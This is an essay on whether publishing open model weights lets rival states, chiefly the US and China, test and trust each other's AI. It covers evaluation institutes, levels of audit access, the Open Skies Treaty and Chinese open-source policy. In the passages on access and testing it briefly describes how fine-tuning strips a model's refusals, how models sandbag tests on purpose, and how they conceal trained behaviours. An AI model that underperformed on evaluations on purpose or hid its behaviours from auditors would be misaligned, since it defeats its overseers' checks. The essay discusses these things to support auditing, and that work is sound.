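# Open AI Model Weights as a Way for Rival States to Check Each Other's AI

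## Open weights, model testing and confidence-building between states

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has put the trained model on the internet, so that anyone with enough computing hardware can download, run, test and change it. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, while the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers. Most of the public debate about open release concerns competition, cost and misuse, but a smaller part concerns relations between states. A government that can download a rival's model can find out what it does without spying or asking permission. Some people think open release therefore builds trust between rivals, above all the United States and China. Others think it builds little trust, or does harm. The debate uses terms from both machine learning and arms control.

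### What a developer releases

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many successive steps, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little, over enormous amounts of example text, to improve the model's predictions. Later rounds train it to follow instructions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model.

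Open-weight models can be expensive to run. On 27 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, many times what a single AI chip can hold in memory, so running the model requires owning or renting a rack of expensive processors.

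Most users never handle a model's weights. They have hosted access, meaning that they use the developer's website or their software sends requests to the developer's programming interface (API), and the model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer sees every question and can refuse to answer, replace the model with another version, or close the account. A government can also cut off access. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic, an American developer, to take two of its models fully offline.

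The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, notes that the producer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access to downloaded copies, monitor their use or intervene against misuse. Outsiders can also train the model further (fine-tuning) to remove its safeguards against misuse, including its trained refusal of dangerous requests. Most of what worries regulators about open weights is convenient for testers. A tester who has the weights can ask the model anything without the developer knowing, repeat the test on the identical model a year later, and record the intermediate numbers in its calculations. Researchers are trying to use these numbers to judge whether a model is being honest. The panel notes that outsiders can check such methods on closed models only if they get deeper access than ordinary customers have.

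A model's weights do not show how it was made. A fully open-source model comes with its training code and its training data, or at least a thorough description of the data, so that others can audit the model and try to reproduce it. According to the panel's comparison, others can adapt an open-weight model but cannot reproduce it. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, calls this "open distribution" and denies that it makes a model open. In his view, open weights let people run a model, but they need open source to determine whether they can trust it. If this were true for every purpose, open weights could not build trust between states, but Landay is thinking of a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. A rival government may have a narrower question, such as whether the model can help someone break into a power grid, and it can partly answer that by testing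 the weights alone.

Whether companies publish the weights of their strongest models follows national lines fairly closely. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models, and Stanford HAI ranks Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, although OpenAI and Google have published smaller ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants, and that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, describes an American strategy built on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, that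 may be losing ground to cheaper open models.

A rival learns less from an old model than from a current one, so it matters how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, put the gap at less than a year in November 2025, and the Chinese releases of summer 2026 narrowed it. American testers can therefore inspect the weights of nearly the best models that Chinese companies have made public, while Chinese testers have at most hosted access to the best American ones. Washington could still change this. In August the administration was weighing closer scrutiny of Chinese open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies had signed an open letter against "premature restrictions".

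### Capability evaluations and the bodies that run them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries to draw out its full ability, rather than how it usually behaves. A model might refuse to write attack software for an ordinary user, but the evaluator wants to know whether it could write some for a user who got past the refusal. The simplest evaluations are fixed exams, which soon become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When all the strong models score near the top, the exam can no longer show which is stronger. Evaluators have therefore moved towards tasks that the model has to carry out. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete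 working attack from it.

Scores depend on the tester as well as the model. A capable model will get a low score if the tester does too little elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. A score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the model's ability. Scores can also mislead if the answers were in the training data, or if the model recognises that it is being tested and performs below its ability (see panel). For a government assessing a rival, underestimates are the dangerous errors.

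The American body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government renamed it in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its present mandate, which is to evaluate both American and "adversary" systems, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to look for backdoors, hidden inputs that switch on behaviour a model does not otherwise show. The mandate also includes ensuring American dominance of international standards, so Beijing is unlikely to regard the center as neutral. The center tests closed American models by agreement, and in May 2026 NIST announced arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

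In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At least one more report came out in July. By November, the center had stopped publishing, had no permanent leader and was reporting informally to a White House office, Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which ABC News carried. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The secrecy affects trust between states because, although a government still learns from its private tests, its rival learns nothing from them about what that government now believes.

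That British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the science ministry. It worked with CAISI on the July report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included ExploitBench among its tests. The two institutes published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they did not need the public release to start testing. Any case for open weights has to rest on what testers can learn with them that they could not learn otherwise.

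Several countries now have institutes of this type, which cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network started in 2024 as a network of "AI safety institutes". Its members compare methods, have run some joint tests, and have published a list of practices and open questions for measuring AI, which NIST announced. China was not among the founding members, so agreement among the network's institutes about a Chinese model is mostly agreement among countries on good terms with Washington.

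The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. No more than two members can share a nationality, and the panel includes two American and two Chinese scientists. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel synthesises existing research, covers only non-military uses of AI and has no power to regulate. It does not test models itself. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and according to its *Preliminary Report* page, the next is due for a UN meeting in May 2027. Its most relevant finding so far is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that governments mainly see whatever test data the developers choose to share.

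### Monitoring, confidence-building and verification

Writers on AI and security often conflate monitoring, confidence-building and verification. Monitoring means finding out what others have. A satellite, for example, can photograph missile silos without anyone's consent. Confidence-building means making your own conduct predictable, so that the other side does not mistake an exercise for an attack. Verification means checking whether a party keeps a specific promise, on the assumption that it may cheat, so it is possible only once a promise has been made.

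Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, and an American laboratory tests it and finds that it gives no real help in designing a dangerous virus. That test is a form of monitoring. If Chinese companies keep publishing each new model soon after they finish it, so that none comes as a surprise, the practice also builds confidence. But if China had promised never to build a model that could help design such a virus, the test would not verify that promise, because a Chinese company could have an unreleased model that breaks it. The United States and China have so far given each other only general commitments on AI, so for now the case for open weights rests mainly on monitoring and confidence-building.

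The idea of confidence-building measures comes from the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives historical examples such as setting up direct telephone lines for nuclear crises and inviting foreign observers to military exercises. Such measures are often voluntary, and states can start small and drop them easily. This makes them attractive where trust is low, but arguably also worth less. Not everyone separates confidence-building from verification. A UN list that the paper follows includes "observation and verification" among the categories of confidence-building.

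The proceedings by Shoker and colleagues record a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research group hosted, where participants drew up a list of confidence-building measures for AI. The list includes crisis hotlines, incident reports, published documents about each model's abilities and risks, joint exercises, and sharing of datasets and evaluations. Shoker and colleagues observe that states resist arrangements that expose too much of their capabilities, but that safety research is partly separate from performance research, so rivals can share safety research while holding back performance research. Publishing weights gives away a model's performance too, so its absence from the list fits this reasoning.

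### The Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies is the closest thing arms control has to a standing policy of letting rivals look. The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed it on 24 March 1992, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2020). Members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory to look at military forces. The treaty was meant to promote openness and did not limit those forces. Its members had flown about 1,500 missions by October 2019.

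The Treaty on Open Skies set strict rules for observation flights. Davis (2021) writes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the United States had a quota of 42 flights a year, as did Russia jointly with Belarus, while other members had 12 or fewer. No state could declare a base or region off limits, and only weather or safety could justify changing a flight. Most members had little or no access to satellites, so the flights gave them an independent source of intelligence, and those without aircraft could join another state's mission. Critics said that satellites had made the treaty obsolete, which was partly true for the great powers.

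Disputes still accumulated. Russia barred flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia from 2010, and in 2014 limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised territory between Poland and Lithuania. The United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in 2017. In 2018 the members could not agree on quotas, and no regular flights took place. That year the State Department formally found Russia in violation for the first time, after more than a decade of reports that had only expressed concern. The United States gave notice of its withdrawal in May 2020 and left the treaty on 22 November.

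Russia then asked the remaining members for binding promises not to pass data from flights over Russia to the Americans. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left on 18 December 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The other 32 members have kept the treaty, but they can no longer fly over Russia or the United States, the two countries that mattered most to it. *The Crash of Open Skies*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that observers had thought from the start that the treaty favoured the United States, since NATO members flew over Russia more often than Russia flew over them. Russia accepted this imbalance for almost two decades, but objected when the United States might still receive the images after it had stopped allowing flights over its own territory.

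Like treaty observation flights, published weights let states, including some with poor intelligence services, look for themselves instead of taking a rival's word. Unlike with the flights, nobody has to offer the same access in return. A state that leaves a treaty can close its airspace, but a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Developers also choose which models to publish, whereas the aircraft flew over whatever was on the ground, at least when the rules held. The alternative is for each side to keep its models secret and for the other to guess what they can do from intelligence reports and company announcements. The question is whether published models give rivals better grounds for trust than secrecy does.

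## The case that published weights let rivals check each other

Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, made the case in June 2026 in The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. They argue that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model, evaluate it and check whether it meets a standard, so "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed". With a closed model, one country has to take the other's word, or the two have to build special machinery for inspection.

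Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had just met in Beijing, and their governments had agreed to more talks on AI. According to American media, the summit agenda included non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools. Loke and Casper think open models are an unusually promising place to start, because both governments want them to flourish. Washington's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and Beijing has long made them central to its industrial strategy. Both governments also have reason to fear a serious attack using an open model, since it could turn the public in either country against all of them. Both sides already look for such dangers. China's internet regulator urged developers of open models last year to assess security flaws more thoroughly, a Chinese think tank with government ties tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and CAISI has tested DeepSeek's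 models.

The proposal does not need a treaty. Policy and technical experts from both countries would form a working group, take advice from each country's leading AI developers, and meet regularly to share concerns and good practices. If that went well, the group could write common standards for high-risk open models and clear up misunderstandings. Its work might later lead to "red lines" that would also cover closed models.

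Loke and Casper make a narrower claim than that open weights build trust in general. They want the two countries to cooperate on the dangers of open models, and rules about those models would cover the same files that testers can download. If both governments agreed that nobody should publish a model that helps amateurs make a virus, either could test every published model against the rule. It is a bigger step to say that a rival's published models reveal enough about the rival to make it less frightening. Governments also could not check red lines for a rival's closed models this way, because outsiders cannot download those models.

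Loke and Casper admit that the plan needs good faith. Chinese policymakers like open models partly because they soften the effect of American limits on chip exports, and American officials worry about losing their technological lead. Loke and Casper warn that in this climate it may be tempting to "weaponize safety standards". A government could, for example, call a rival's models unsafe to keep them out of its market.

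Much of the technology industry also believes that outsiders can usefully check open models. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) has more than 270 signatories by Microsoft's count. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed within days, but Anthropic did not. The signatories say that closed models can be breached, misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that open weights let many teams find and fix faults. They concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace.

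The signatories do not discuss checks between states. They want American leadership, more competition and less dependence on a few providers, and many of them sell chips, computing or software that open models make more valuable. A commentary from the think tank Brookings, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), also argues from American interests. On security, it argues that anyone can scrutinise an open model, while only a closed model's own developers examine its inner workings. The industry's support is therefore some evidence that outside testing is useful, but little evidence that it reassures a rival state.

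The full argument, from open release to trust between rivals, has four premises:

1. Outsiders, including the rival government, can run the model.
2. Their tests measure what the rival worries about.
3. Both sides believe the results.
4. Knowing the results makes each side less afraid of the other.

Loke, Casper and the letter's signatories mostly defend the claims about running and testing models, and offer much less support for those about belief and fear.

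### Running the model

Washington and Beijing can both run any model that a company publishes, since the hardware is a small cost for either government. Both can also get the files without much difficulty. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing models, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies, according to Loke and Casper. But neither government can check a model this way until someone publishes it. American companies keep their best models closed, so for now the United States can check Chinese models more than China can check American ones.

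### The ladder of access

What a test can show depends on how much of the model the tester can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights and everything the model computes with them. This includes the activations, which are the intermediate numbers in the calculation, and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. A state examining another's model could have one of four levels of access.

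| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Read the developer's results and compare them with other claims | Any test of its own |
| Hosted access | Set exams, write prompts that try to get past the safeguards, and search for such prompts by trial and error | The ability that refusals and filters hide, and any view of internal activity |
| Hosted access with safeguards off | Run the same tests on a version that does not refuse, for a better estimate of the most the model can do | Internal activity, and usually further training |
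| Full weights | Do all of this, use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, study and alter its internal activity, and train it further | The training data and methods, and any model the developer has not published |

A developer's report is only as reliable as the developer is candid. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some developers give results only for the model with its safeguards on. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if users found a way round the safeguards.

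Hosted access lets outsiders run their own tests, but Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover. Testers can show that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but failing to find one proves very little. Refusals also hide some abilities, and request limits may leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics.

Turning off the safeguards stops the refusals, but the developer has to agree to it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. An American company would be very unlikely to give a Chinese state laboratory such a model, and the American government would be very unlikely to allow it. Rivals can therefore realistically choose only between ordinary hosted access and the full weights.

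Even evaluators whom a company trusts often get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. A government that has downloaded the weights can study them for as long as it likes, but it can start only after the release, when everyone else has the model too.

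Opinions differ on how much access an audit needs. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and suits AI well, because auditors can easily question a system repeatedly and see how it would behave in practice, and only some purposes need more. Casper and colleagues want deeper access for any audit meant to be strict, but they do not say that developers must publish their weights to provide it. Auditors could run white-box tests through a special interface, or on the developer's premises, without taking a copy of the weights. Supporters of private inspection build on this idea, so the general case for deep access is not enough to justify open release.

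### What weights add to hosted access

Testers can learn a good deal without the weights, as the early assessment of Kimi K3 showed, but they cannot get a copy that stays the same from a hosted service. The company running the service can change the model without telling its customers, often to cut costs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven of the services differed from the original by more than chance would explain.

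A government that has a model's published weights can also check whether a hosted version is the same model. Nobody outside the company could do this for a closed model, because the comparison needs the original weights. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) can now detect a provider that substitutes another model only a tenth of the time, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. It kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services in the trial.

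Testing on one's own machines also keeps the tests private. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a dishonest provider could recognise questions from a well-known exam and treat them differently. The questions may also be sensitive. A rival that saw a series of prompts about a particular pathogen or piece of power-station software would learn what the testing government knows and what worries it. Downloaded weights solve both problems, but a developer can still train a model to do well on public exams before releasing it, so testers also need questions that the developer has never seen.

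Weights also let a tester examine what happens inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can test whether a model panders to users' politics only by trying many conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between users who call themselves conservative and users who call themselves liberal. If it does not, the model has no basis for treating them differently, which is better evidence than any number of conversations that show no pandering. An American laboratory could use the same approach to test whether a Chinese model's internal activity differs when its user is American.

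The evidence for such methods is mixed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal activity often revealed substantial bias where input-output tests had found little. *AuditBench* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find behaviours, such as flattery, that researchers had trained models to have and to conceal. Tools that read internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and hardly changed it on another. The best black-box tools did better. White-box methods may well improve, but at present having the weights does not guarantee that a government will learn much more about a model than it could by questioning it well.

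Further training has a clearer advantage. Casper and colleagues report that a small number of examples can undo a model's refusal training almost entirely. A tester with the weights can therefore get a version without refusals, which no rival would hand over. Extra training can also bring out ability that a model is hiding. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a single worked example from the test restored the full performance of models that had learned to do badly on purpose. The auditors still misjudged three of the five models, partly because honest models sometimes improved too. Those errors matter less to a government that mainly wants to know the worst a model could do than to one trying to catch a rival cheating.

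### Whether both sides would believe the results

With published weights, neither government has to accept the other's report. If Chinese scientists doubt an American score, they can download the same file and repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to one version of a model is important for this kind of replication and makes it harder for developers to show only their best runs.

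But the scientists need the test as well as the model. Two honest laboratories can get different results from identical weights if one tries harder to draw out the model's capabilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that the field needs openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights". Governments have good reasons to resist this, since a published test of biological knowledge could be dangerous and developers could train their models to pass it. Keeping a test secret helps prevent such cheating but also stops a rival from repeating the test. The working group that Loke and Casper propose might ease the problem by agreeing on some common tests while each side kept others secret.

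Replication is also more convincing when it shows that a model has a dangerous capability than when it suggests that the model lacks one. If American testers find that a Chinese model can break into a certain kind of server, they can demonstrate it to Chinese officials. But if Chinese testers report that the model cannot do it, the Americans may always suspect that someone more skilful could have succeeded. Trust depends largely on this second kind of finding.

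### Whether knowledge lowers fear

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considers how openness affects rivalry. He separates openness about science and code from openness about an AI project's capabilities, goals and plans. If outsiders know what AI can do, governments and societies have more time to prepare. For that, they need to know about capabilities and plans, but not the technical details.

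Bostrom thinks a drawback of openness about technical details is that it brings competitors closer together. If making a very advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished, a developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with competitors close behind might lose its lead to somebody less careful. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities could also intensify the race, but he is much more favourable to openness about goals, which may build trust and reduce the pressure to cut corners. He thinks sharing can also help, because developers who expect to benefit from AI even when a competitor gets there first have less reason to hurry. This works only if they can count on the sharing to continue, so a policy that a developer can reverse is not enough.

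A weights release does not fit neatly into Bostrom's scheme, because it both shows a rival what a model can do and gives the rival the model. It therefore brings some of the tighter competition along with the foresight. The release reveals little about the developer's goals and nothing about its government's, and it does not guarantee that the developer will release the next model's weights.

Whether the knowledge calms anyone also depends on what they believed before. Tests would reassure American officials who overestimate Chinese models and alarm those who underestimate them. Either way, officials would have a more accurate picture and fewer surprises, which would be some help in a crisis but is not the same as trust. Loke and Casper partly avoid this difficulty by starting with misuse by third parties. If a test shows that a published model could help terrorists, the shared threat gives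 both governments a reason to work together.

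## The Chinese government's case for open-source AI

China's government has promoted open-source AI at international meetings since 2023, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In its main official texts, the government presents open source as a way to speed up innovation and give poorer countries access to AI, and it mostly treats safety as a separate subject. It does not argue in these texts that rivals have less to fear from Chinese AI because they can download and test it, although it could.

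Chinese officials use the term "open source" loosely. It can cover shared code, documents and platforms as well as models whose weights alone are public. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces Xi Jinping's wording to a 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's language models. The term now includes open weights but keeps its broader meaning, so an official call for open source is not necessarily a promise to publish weights.

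### Open source in the official texts

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for sharing AI knowledge and making AI technology open source, and states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also calls for aid to developing countries "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity", as quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

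Beijing went into more detail in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out of the World AI Conference in Shanghai and was published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Only one of the plan's 13 points mentions open source. It calls for countries to build cross-border open-source communities, set up "secure, reliable open-source platforms" and share technical documentation. The reasons are mainly economic: open source makes it easier to innovate, avoids paying twice for the same work, and makes AI services more accessible. The plan does not mention model weights. It also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits sharing to "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources".

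The plan does not define "non-sensitive", so each government can presumably decide for itself. This limit may not hinder sharing with developing countries much, because a hospital or a weather service can do a lot with a model that nobody considers sensitive. It matters much more if rivals are supposed to check each other, because almost any country would consider a model that is very good at finding software flaws sensitive, and that is the kind of model a rival most wants to test.

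Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026 in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his keynote at the next World AI Conference. He told delegates that they should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". This is the speech's only sentence on open source, and it comes in a passage about economic growth and industrial upgrading. None of his practical promises requires anyone to publish a model. They were 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training programmes and seminars, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system.

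The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier, was founded at the same conference. It is based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed as founding members, according to Cheung and Wang. They compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender that China set up about a decade ago, except that WAICO mainly offers access to models instead of money. Members already have much of that access, since anyone can download the models.

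Also on 17 July, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other departments issued an action plan covering eight areas of international cooperation, including open source, data, computing power and training. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan encourages countries to build international open-source communities together, in an "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed" ecosystem. The wording is close to that of the 2025 plan, and the aim is again wider access.

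### Transparency in the Chinese argument

Beijing favours transparency but does not connect it with open source. The 2025 Action Plan mentions transparency in its point on safety, along with a system for testing AI and the sharing of information about risks and threats. Another point, on help for developing countries, includes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which presumably means that one country would accept another's test results. Loke and Casper like open models for nearly the opposite reason, because no country would have to accept another's word. The two ideas could work together, since open weights let one country repeat another's tests, but the Action Plan does not make that link.

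Xi also did not suggest in his speech that governments might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's models. He said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", but by this he seems to mean that people must keep it under control. On security between states, he mainly complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI and put their own security above that of others. Beijing often makes the same complaint about American export controls.

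Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is now an academic at Tsinghua University, came much closer to the transparency argument. According to the BBC, she argued on a panel just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that open source makes AI safer because people can see how it works and have a better chance of finding and fixing problems. She also said that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Yoshua Bengio, who was on the same panel, replied that criminals can misuse open models, though he granted that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. Fu no longer held government office, and she was defending open source as good for safety in general. But her argument extends easily to rival states, since the American government can also look for problems in an open Chinese model.

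Chinese scholars also argue that closed models prevent oversight, but they mean American models. According to the work that Cheung and Wang summarise, a country that relies on a foreign closed model takes on the usual risks of hosted access. If it has the weights, its government, banks and armed forces can run the model offline and test it on classified data. This is a good reason for China to want open models at home, and other countries could use it to justify preferring Chinese open models over American closed ones. But the argument is about dependence on a supplier, so it doesn't address the different worry of a rival that never intends to use Chinese AI.

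Chinese companies have a commercial reason to care about trust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said in an interview that an American customer will not accept a Chinese company's API, so the company has to be open to get into that market. Many American companies already use Chinese open models, so they evidently find some reassurance in running a model on their own machines. But they are reassured mainly because their data stays in-house, and they can be confident of that without knowing anything about China's most advanced AI or its government's intentions.

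### Other reasons for openness

Most outside analysts think Beijing supports open models because they help China. Cheung and Wang see scarce computing power as the main reason. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. A company that publishes its weights gets free improvements from developers around the world and does not have to run the model for every user. Webster adds that limited chip supplies make it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their customers and train the next model at the same time.

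Open weights also help China's chipmakers catch up with Nvidia, whose position depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. When weights are public, Huawei and other Chinese firms can adapt their chips and software to a popular model directly. Liang estimates that it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

A third motive is influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, writes that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it works better than exporting the rules alone. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes a similar point in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford project. She sees a rare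 opportunity for China to make other countries depend on its technology while there is no cheap, open American alternative. She also sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies, but doubts it will matter much unless a broader range of countries joins.

Beijing answers that it is providing a public good. Xi told the conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo, and he presented WAICO as a response to requests from developing countries. He also said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put such principles above its political preferences, and cites Taiwan's effort to build its own language model as a case where it probably would not. However, a country that has downloaded the weights depends less on Beijing than it would with a hosted service, although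 it still depends on China for the next model.

American officials have also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On this view, China is giving away copies of American work. In late July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second point is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it makes the denial less convincing.

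American testers learn the same things from a set of weights whether the company published it out of generosity or to sell cloud services. The motives matter more for predicting whether the releases will continue. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for now. Most people lack the hardware to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, he said, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. If officials reason the same way, they see little risk in openness because China is behind. That argument would weaken as Chinese models caught up, and so would the case for letting Americans examine them.

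The companies do not all agree on openness either. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max. In January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about API income. Schaefer expects the cost of training to make closed models more tempting.

### Proposals for tiered release

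Webster thinks people have misread Xi's line on open source as a firm decision in its favour. Xi's next point was that laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response should keep AI "always under human control", and near the end he called for better measures against loss of control. The Chinese government routinely insists on development and security together, and Webster thinks it has not yet decided how to balance them for open models. It clearly has the power to stop a release but did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials presumably judged the risk of each acceptable.

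Chinese legal scholars have proposed more formal rules. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. At a round table convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic and general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, with at most a limited release under strict control. This was one academic's suggestion, but by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same reasoning to the general public.

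Meanwhile, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. It recalled that report in an October story carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Cheung and Wang add that officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stressed at the time that officials had decided nothing, and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

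OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes consultations about how to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups, and about limits on sending training data abroad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, could not tell whether officials wanted to prevent dangerous behaviour by AI or keep know-how from leaking. The motive matters for relations with Washington. If Beijing withholds a model because it could help terrorists, the Americans may well approve, and Loke and Casper's working group could discuss which models should be withheld. But American officials would have a new reason to worry if Beijing withheld a model to keep a commercial or military lead, because they could not examine it.

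### The draft export catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Exporters need a licence for restricted technology and may not export prohibited technology at all.

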